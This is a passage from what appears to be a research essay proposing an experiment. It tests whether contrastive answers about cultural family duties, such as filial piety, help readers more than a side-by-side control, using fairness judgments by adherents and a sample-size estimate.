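An experiment could show whether contrast works better than simpler ways of answering. Researchers might collect 40 real questions about family duties from people in several countries and have one model answer each question in four ways. The first three, already described, would use the language of autonomy, survey figures, and contrast. The fourth, a control, would place two labelled accounts side by side, as long and as informative as the contrast but without a common question. Without this control, a good result for contrast might only mean that longer answers with more facts are more helpful.

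The model should write the answers from a general instruction, and the researchers should keep the bad ones. Otherwise they would be testing their own editing skill and would learn little about the answers users would receive.

Informed adherents of both traditions would judge whether each account is fair. For filial piety, they might include scholars of the Confucian texts, sons and daughters-in-law who have nursed a parent, and people who have turned against the tradition's demands. The researchers should ask about fairness separately from liking, because the readers in Wu and Piper's study liked GPT-4o's morals without having to recognise their own tradition in them. They should also report each group's judgements on their own, since an average could look good even if nearly every daughter-in-law had rejected the account.

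For the new-case test, people who don't know the tradition would read one answer and then consider a case it does not mention, such as the sister's offer. They would predict what adherents would say and explain why. Adherents would mark the explanations without knowing which answer each person had read. Another group would read no answer at all, to show how many people can work it out anyway. The main result would be

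benefit = share of sound explanations after the contrast − share after the side-by-side control.

Suppose half of the control group gives sound explanations. With one case per person, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The reverse test is easier to run. Researchers could remove the traditions' names and ask readers which view the writer seems to take for granted. They could also count how often the writer applies phrases such as "in some cultures" to only one side.

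Existing tests cover parts of this design. Razeghi recommends AmbigQA, which measures whether a system finds the different acceptable answers to an ambiguous question, but its questions are factual. The test on cultural expectations that Kommers and colleagues cite shows that researchers can recruit many people from the relevant cultures. Neither test compares a contrast with other ways of presenting the same moral views.

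If adherents found the side-by-side accounts just as fair, and readers of those accounts explained new cases just as well, the common question would have added nothing. Developers could then use Razeghi's labelled horizons, which would be simpler to write. The researchers should also ask people before and after reading whether they favour taking the job. If contrastive answers moved more of them towards taking it than the control did, the format might be favouring autonomy.
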